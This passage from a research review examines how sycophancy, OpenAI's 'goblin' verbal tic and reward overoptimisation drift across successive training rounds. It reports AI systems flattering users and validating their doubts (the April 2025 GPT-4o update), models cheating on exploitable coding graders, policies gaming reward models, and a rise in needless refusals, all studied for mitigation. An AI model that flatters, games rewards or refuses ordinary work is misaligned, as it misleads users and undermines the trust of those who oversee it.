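If m₁ is twice m₀, λ is β ln 2, which exactly cancels the advantage. Training with this penalty gives a corrected policy that is closer in KL to the policy trained without it than any other policy that agrees no more often than the starting model. The corrected policy scores lower on the original objective (reward minus the KL penalty) by β times its KL divergence from the uncorrected policy.

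Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so the practical drawbacks are harder to estimate. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single λ, which limits agreement only on average. Training also needs a detector that identifies the user's stance and whether the response endorses it, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will train the model to contradict users who are right. Earlier, Papadatos and Freedman did reduce sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among sampled responses.

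Even a perfect penalty would leave in place any sycophancy the starting model had. If each round used the latest model as its baseline, any increase the detector missed would become part of the next round's baseline and go unpenalized.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

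The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophantic rewards.

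OpenAI didn't test specifically for sycophancy before the release. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a trial that measures what users like can't easily catch a model that pleases them too much. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

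The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

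The sycophancy in the April version of GPT-4o was a failure of one update, so it is weak evidence of drift over many. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training, but it published no sycophancy scores for them. It also describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so it may not have trained the April version from its predecessor's weights.

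### More optimisation within one round

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that stronger optimisation doesn't raise every kind of sycophancy. They used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Selecting from more answers reduced how often the chosen answer adopted a user's mistaken answer or repeated a user's false claim about who wrote a poem. As Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed, however, the model repeated such false claims more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text.

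The same reward can therefore have opposite effects depending on the method and the starting model, as the covariance formula allows. When Sharma and colleagues changed the reward model's input to include a request for truthful answers, the selected answers were consistently less sycophantic. They also noted that the language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

### From one training stage to the next

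There is little evidence on how sycophancy changes across rounds of preference training. The closest studies measure a model at successive stages of training, and most of the models went through only one preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models this way in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores as percentages.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
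|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or indulges in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
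| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in the opinion and advice tests came before preference training. OLMo 3's largest later increase, 11.7 points on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which used no preference data.

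These results are evidence against preference training as the main cause of sycophancy, at least in small models, but they don't rule out that it contributes. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Tülu 3's bias towards the user grew by about a fifth during preference training, from 34.8 to 42.0 points above neutral. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence.

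A model may give way more often because the user's claim influences it more or because it held its own answer less firmly to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures both in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user simply objected, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base did, even when both had held them equally firmly. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A model's confidence before the user objects therefore doesn't guarantee the small p that limits the shift in Shapira and colleagues'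 formula.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, partly disagree about the origin of sycophancy. Across 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages, they found that most models gave way under pressure before any post-training. This disagreement could arise because they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and a base model may more readily abandon a verdict it didn't generate. Between the base and final models, the extra probability of giving way to an opposing opinion typically rose or fell by 0.11, depending on the lineage. Post-training also largely determined which questions a model gave way on, so two versions with the same average can give way on different questions.

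### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Preference training clearly increased sycophancy in one case, though not by the route Shapira and colleagues describe. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, but their test used different questions and longer, escalating rebuttals, so whether a round looks harmful can depend on the test.

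The preference data contained no examples of a model caving to a user. Preferred answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% vs. 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports almost no sycophantic signal in the data, even with refined probes of the model's internal states.

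Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

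The covariance theorem can still apply, since it holds for any reward, including the implicit one in DPO, but its explanation of where the bias comes from fails here. Even removing 60,000 suspicious examples didn't help. The researchers suggest choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy. Reversing the labels would be a poor remedy in practice, because it trains the model to imitate the weaker writer.

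If developers use one generation of models to write the preferred answers for the next, sycophancy could pass between generations without anyone rewarding it. Each student in these experiments went through only one preference round, so it is unknown whether sycophancy would grow over several generations. Roe and colleagues found that repeated DPO amplified a different trait, optimism, when each round started from the latest model.

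### Successive released versions

Comparisons of released models show rises and falls but no steady growth. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average scores rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, an increase it calls reliable but modest, then fell back to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an Anthropic audit in which Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60. Across a wider range of models, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found only a small upward trend since 2024, which could easily be chance (p = 0.136).

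New versions often differ in their pretraining, data and reward signals, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of another preference round, but they do show that sycophancy can decline from one version to the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that, in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Such results can be unstable. When the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through its API in October, the balance of good and bad behaviour was the reverse of what another team had measured in August.

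## A verbal habit that spread through successive GPT-5 models

Comparisons of released models rarely show why a trait changed, but OpenAI investigated the cause of one odd trait in its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, which grew over several releases between November 2025 and April 2026. The habit did little harm, but it was much easier to measure than sycophancy because unusual words can be counted.

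### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

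GPT-5.1 may have amplified a habit that earlier models already had. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from November 2024 and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025, probably also with GPT-4o. But these are one person's chats, and some of the uses may be ordinary English, since people have long blamed gremlins for technical faults.

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This concentration alone doesn't prove that training was at fault, since the prompt encourages whimsical answers and people who choose Nerdy may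 talk about fantasy more than others do.

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with the creature words.

That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would separate the word's effect from the style's, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test. The word would probably have spread whether the reward favored the word or the style, because reinforcement learning makes the whole answer more likely, including words that tend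 to accompany the rewarded style.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without it. When OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If the word started in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of others, tripling both rates would bring them to 6% and 0.06%. A habit can therefore grow by the same proportion in both kinds of answer and still look confined to one personality.

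The two rates rose in parallel, which is good evidence that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. But another reward in the same run could have raised both, and OpenAI doesn't report repeating the run without the Nerdy reward.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself. A reward for playful style favours some answers that contain a creature word such as "goblin", so the model uses the word more often in its training answers. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word even more likely. The next time reinforcement learning rewards playfulness, more of the candidate answers contain the word.

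This loop can make a word more common if the selection of examples favours it, or if the examples come from a setting where it is already common. Copying alone wouldn't, because a model that perfectly imitates its own ordinary answers uses each word as often as before. Suppose goblins appear in 5% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of ordinary answers. If a tenth of the fine-tuning examples are Nerdy answers with the Nerdy prompt removed, and the rest are ordinary answers, 0.59% of the examples mention goblins. A model that imitates them will mention goblins in ordinary answers nearly six times as often as before. OpenAI doesn't say whether it mixed its data this way.

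OpenAI measured how strongly the reward favored creature words and how much their use rose during reinforcement learning. It also found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say which model wrote those examples, or how often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins if it had been trained without them. The loop is therefore a plausible explanation, but no experiment has measured how much each step contributed.

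### Why GPT-5.5 relapsed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. That drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because if Nerdy still accounted for two thirds of the mentions, switching its users to ordinary answers would remove nearly all of that share without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left Nerdy out. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

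The habit could have reached GPT-5.5 in several ways. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's training started from GPT-5.4's weights. If it did, the habit may have come with them. If it started from a separate pretrained model, as OpenAI's description of post-training for GPT-4o would suggest, the habit may have come from fine-tuning data written by earlier models. The Nerdy reward may also still have been in use, in which case GPT-5.5 could have learned part of the habit from that reward.

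A developer can remove a trait inherited through weights by returning to an older checkpoint. But even a completely new model can pick up a trait from the data, so in that case the developer has to clean the data. Drift can also accumulate across releases connected only by data, though these aren't successive rounds in the strict sense, because none of them starts from the previous one's weights. OpenAI doesn't report testing whether the goblin habit compounded as it spread.

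*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post from late April 2026, describes a test run outside OpenAI on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in only two of 50 answers. The post's author took these results as evidence against a training artefact. They are compatible with OpenAI's results, however, because OpenAI had measured real conversations, and a one-word answer cannot contain a metaphor.

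### A controlled version of the habit

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models to mention goblins. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers containing the word under one system prompt, then tested the models under others. They repeated this with 15 system prompts and three other habits, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tests.

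To predict which habits would spread beyond their training prompt, Zhao and colleagues averaged a model's internal states over 10,000 web texts under each prompt, before any fine-tuning, and compared the result with the average under no system prompt. The closer the two were, the more widely a habit tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Goblins spread widely when the training prompt was generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They mostly stayed with the training prompt when it was "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, and their rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

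This makes the spread of OpenAI's goblins a little harder to explain, but earlier training can make a later habit less confined to the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under a different prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 for a model that had skipped the goblin round. This is close to the test for compounding, since the earlier round seems to have made the sycophancy spread further to other prompts. But the gap is an imperfect measure, because it also shrinks if the model learns the habit less well under the training prompt.

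A penalty on changes to the model's default behaviour kept the goblins in place. The training loss was

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[f_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big],$$

where f₀ is the original model, f_θ the model in training, x a user's request and s₀ the default prompt, with no system message added. The penalty leaves the model free to change under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried replay, training on the original model's answers under the default prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

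| Model | Method | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The habit in OpenAI's models came from reinforcement learning, where a similar penalty had a different effect. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the test prompt. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and kept most of its gain in accuracy. They suggest the penalty stopped the model from discovering the trick often enough to be rewarded for it. A developer trying to prevent cheating would want this result, but one who wants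 a quirk to survive within one personality might lose it altogether.

### The fixes and later evidence

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins from later training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. The instruction, which Willison (2026) recorded on 28 April, banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban appeared twice in the prompt and became public before OpenAI explained it. Such an instruction can suppress the words but does not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

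Filtering words out of the training data may miss subtler traces of a habit. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model instructed to love a particular animal paraphrased unrelated texts. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. The preference transferred to some extent even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such hidden transmission to LoRA adapters, so it may not occur when a developer updates all the weights. Neither paper tested OpenAI's filter.

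There is little evidence on whether the fixes held. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), newer models began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, which covers material up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. No one seems to have published a count of creature words for any model after GPT-5.5.

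### When the spread is useful

Behaviour that developers want can also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with invented conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

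The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a narrower experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the resulting model also cheated less on impossible coding tasks. It scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the comparison model.

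Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a kind of control that the goblin investigation lacked. They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, and saw no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Since the conversations alone didn't produce the effect, the reward must have caused most of it.

Less welcome behavior also spread, with the refusal rate in everyday chats rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain the main result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

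The beneficial training may also protect a model in later rounds. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one with the beneficial training and one that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Both got much worse at answering health questions, but on a general test of misalignment, the first model's score fell by 0.08 and the second's by 0.36. This is the opposite of compounding, but the protection could come from reinforcement learning in general, because the second model had received none.

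## Restarting each preference round or continuing from the last model

A developer who returns to an older checkpoint to remove an unwanted trait also loses the improvements made since. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting with continuing over four rounds of RLHF. They tracked both the true quality of the policy's answers and its reward-model scores to detect overoptimisation.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

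Measuring true quality this often would take a huge number of human judgements, so Wolf and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained the policy, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on instructions, against much smaller reward models, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others.

In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better one. The researchers fitted a new small reward model to those choices, then used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models, treating the large model's score as the true one.

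Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a similar set-up in 2022 to study overoptimisation within one round. According to Wolf and colleagues, the 2022 experiments showed that more preference data and larger reward models reduce overoptimisation. They also showed that the size of the policy doesn't change the shape of the curve, which partly justifies experiments on such a small policy.

In the first round, the policy overoptimised badly. Once its KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200, the true score collapsed. The KL penalty could hardly have prevented this, because with β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 lowered the reward by only 0.02.

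### Which preference data and reward models to keep

Wolf and colleagues first varied the reward model's training data while restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round. They trained the reward model on the latest preferences alone, on all preferences so far, or on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. By the fourth round, all three options prevented the collapse at high KL.

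Keeping all the data worked best. The mixed sample was only slightly better than the latest data alone, although it covered every round. This suggests keeping everything helps mostly because it provides more data, four times as much by the fourth round. The compute needed to train the reward model grows at the same rate.

With all the data and a restarted policy, the true scores rose over the rounds, and the gap between them and the small model's scores shrank. The improvement largely levelled off after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores also made the two reward models look more alike than they were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full score distributions, the models' scores diverged again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. More rounds might not remove the remaining overoptimisation, because a small change in the reward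 model can produce a very different policy, which then needs new preference data.

The second choice was how to use the reward models from earlier rounds. The researchers tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. At 70 million parameters, none of these clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well by the fourth round as training on all the data. Both methods require running every reward model during policy training.

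### Where the policy starts

The third choice was the policy's starting point. It could restart from the supervised model, continue from the last policy, or start partway between the last round's first and final weights:

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_k+\eta\,\theta^{\text{end}}_k,$$

where η lies between 0 and 1. In effect, each round passes on a share η of the change it made. Suppose η is 0.5 and every round moves the weights one unit in the same direction. The fourth round then starts 1.5 units from the supervised model, compared with three units for a policy that always continues. Interpolation therefore slows the drift of the starting point but doesn't put a limit on it.

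Restarting was the most reliable option. The continuing policy carried its KL divergence from round to round, overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. In the third and fourth rounds, its mean true score did not rise above zero, although zero has no special meaning because a reward model's training fixes only the differences between scores. A policy that restarted each time, with preference data sampled in the same way, improved in every round.

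Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different answers. PPO learns by comparing a policy's answers, so it can learn little once they are nearly all alike.

Interpolation steadily improved results on average, but it didn't match restarting within four rounds and couldn't recover the worst runs. It did much better with the larger reward model. Restarting gives up the gains that continued optimisation could bring, and Wolf and colleagues think interpolation might eventually match or overtake it.

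This experiment resembles the test for compounding, because similar later rounds helped a fresh policy but not one that had been through earlier rounds. The match isn't exact, because each policy wrote the answers for its own preference data. The continuing policy had also trained for 24,000 PPO steps by the end, while the restarted one had trained for only 6,000 since its last restart. A fresh policy trained for 24,000 steps in a single round might have failed too, so the harm may come from the total amount of optimisation rather than the division into rounds.

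The models were also very small. Larger reward models might have made continuing from the last model less harmful, as they did for interpolation. The simulated judge had one consistent set of preferences, whereas human raters disagree.

### The lost rhymes of Llama 2

A single average score can't reveal the loss of a particular skill. Meta encountered this problem while training its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, which Meta trained as more than a million human preference comparisons arrived in weekly batches. Before each new round, Meta gathered preferences on the latest models' answers to keep its reward models accurate.

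Meta trained the early versions with rejection sampling. It sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model, selected one using the best available reward model, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. Up to V3, these answers came only from the preceding version. V3 was better overall, but it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems.

In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance.

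One likely reason is that a skill can disappear if each version learns only from its predecessor. If V2 rhymes a little less often than V1, V3's training data has fewer rhymes, and V3 may write fewer still. Adding answers from V1 restores the missing examples, much as replay protects task skills. But Meta noticed the loss by reading poems and published no figures for it. The reward models were also improving between rounds, so the added answers may not be the only cause of the recovery.

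*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta still usually took answers from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but sometimes from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill.

Other developers restart the weights and pass on only selected data. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), correct answers from each round of reinforcement learning are used to train a new supervised model, and the next round starts from that model. Filters remove endless repetition and other oddities that could spread through the data, as the goblins did. The model improved over four rounds, though the paper doesn't compare this method with continuing from the last policy.

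A similar approach in *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) raised an average mathematics score from 60.37 to 62.24, but the improved model had also been through a second phase of reinforcement learning. *Learning to Fold* (2026) gives an informal example from robotics, a prizewinning policy for folding clothes. Four times, the policy's developer went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including data from the newer checkpoints. This reliably got rid of habits that continuous training had not improved.

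### Continuing with a new reference

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides the best case for continuing from the last model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight consecutive runs, never resetting the policy to its original weights. The training set contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and programs checked the answers. The approach is called ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning.

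ProRL instead periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and clears the optimizer's running averages. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and moves away from it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the penalty eventually dominates the training objective, and progress stalls after a few hundred steps.

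The clearest evidence for these resets comes from the first two runs. When Liu, Diao and colleagues extended the first run, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the reference and the optimizer and resumed with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. It is unclear which reset mattered more, because β was 0.0001, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, and outdated gradient averages can do harm on their own, as they did with the simulated ant.

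The complete training improved on the starting model by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles, according to the paper's conclusion. (The results section gives slightly higher figures for three of these.) Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, because the original model had put even easy answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The total gain can't be credited to the resets alone, because the researchers also added data, penalised answers that didn't end properly, and changed the number and length of sampled answers between runs.

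Resets did not allow improvement to go on indefinitely either. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a model that had already trained for 3,000 steps with a later version of ProRL. The model's mathematics score had levelled off and then declined with further training on 16 sampled answers per problem, but it started improving again with 512. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing among 16 samples, but only a 0.6% chance of not appearing among 512. When no sample contains such an answer, training can make it even less likely.

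### How training can lose its best answers

Continuing can stall even if the reward is perfect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse a simplified policy in which every answer has its own adjustable score. Basic reinforcement learning changes the score of answer y in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Common answers therefore get larger updates than rare ones.

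Suppose the best answer earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 10%, a good answer earns 0.9 and has 70%, and a bad one earns 0 and has 20%. The average reward is 0.73. The update is 0.119 for the good answer and only 0.027 for the best one. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best answer is less likely than before, although the average reward has risen. Its updates shrink further as it gets rarer.

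Huang and colleagues proved that this can greatly slow learning. In their example, the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the maximum reward. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to approach the maximum, and a weak penalty doesn't protect the rare best answer.

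Resetting the reference permits a strong penalty, because each stage has to make only a small improvement. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, the gap to the maximum reward after t stages is at most

$$\frac{\beta\ln C}{t},$$

where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to give a best answer. With β = 1 and C = 6, the gap is below 0.1 after 18 stages. Huang and colleagues extended the result to stages that end close enough to their optimum, for policies that train a final layer on fixed features.

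This supports ProRL's resets more than its weak penalty. The theory also takes the reward as given, so "best" means only highest-scoring. If a learned reward model overrates a flattering or long-winded answer, resets would help the policy reach that answer too.

### Are checkable rewards the explanation?

Checkable rewards could explain why the two lines of work seem to give opposite advice. A program that verifies a sum is as accurate for the hundredth version of a model as for the first, whereas a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Learned reward models still have this weakness. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy's performance on the MindEval benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, both with single replies and in simulated conversations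 of up to four replies.

But resets can also help with a learned reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed reference with periodic resets, using the same reward model throughout each run. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. A larger reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers to instructions.

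| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets clearly improved three of the four summarising models but none of the models trained on instructions. In the instruction experiments, the researchers stopped each run early according to its win rate, which may have left less overoptimisation for resets to prevent.

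In the idealised calculation for response length, repeated resets have the same result as a smaller β with a fixed reference. But Ackermann and colleagues found no value of β that matched the resets on Pythia 1B. They think the difference comes from the path training takes. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and levelled off. If training continued past that point, the policy settled where small changes to its weights affected the reward less, and the reward model made smaller errors on the policy's answers. The next stage then began with a more accurate reward. Directly penalising large gradients worked better than resets on the instructions, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. The same resets brought no consistent benefit to DPO, which has no separate reward model.

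Continuing from the last model can also fail when the rewards are checkable. In *RLoop* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning with such rewards collapsed after about 750 steps, when the gradients became extremely large. A series of shorter runs, each starting from a refreshed policy, remained stable for 800 steps in total. The paper suggests the long run overfitted, since it had gone through the training problems about 45 times.

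The advice also conflicts less than it seems to, because ProRL resets the reference while Wolf and colleagues recommend resetting the policy. In ProRL, Liu, Diao and colleagues watched validation scores and intervened when they fell or stalled. They also took several measures to keep the model's answers varied, such as sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, so a policy carried over from the previous round could start the next one already overoptimised and with little variety in its answers.

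*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, advises that a reference meant to preserve the original model's abilities should stay fixed, with a larger β or earlier stopping. It suggests a β of at least 0.001, ten times the value used in both the NVIDIA runs and Wolf and colleagues' experiments. It considers frequent resets safe only with an algorithm designed for a moving reference.

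None of these experiments isolates the effect of the starting weights. Wolf and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference model together, while Liu, Diao and colleagues never restarted the weights. A clearer answer would need an experiment that varies the starting weights and the reference model separately, tests both learned and checkable rewards, and keeps the total amount of training the same.
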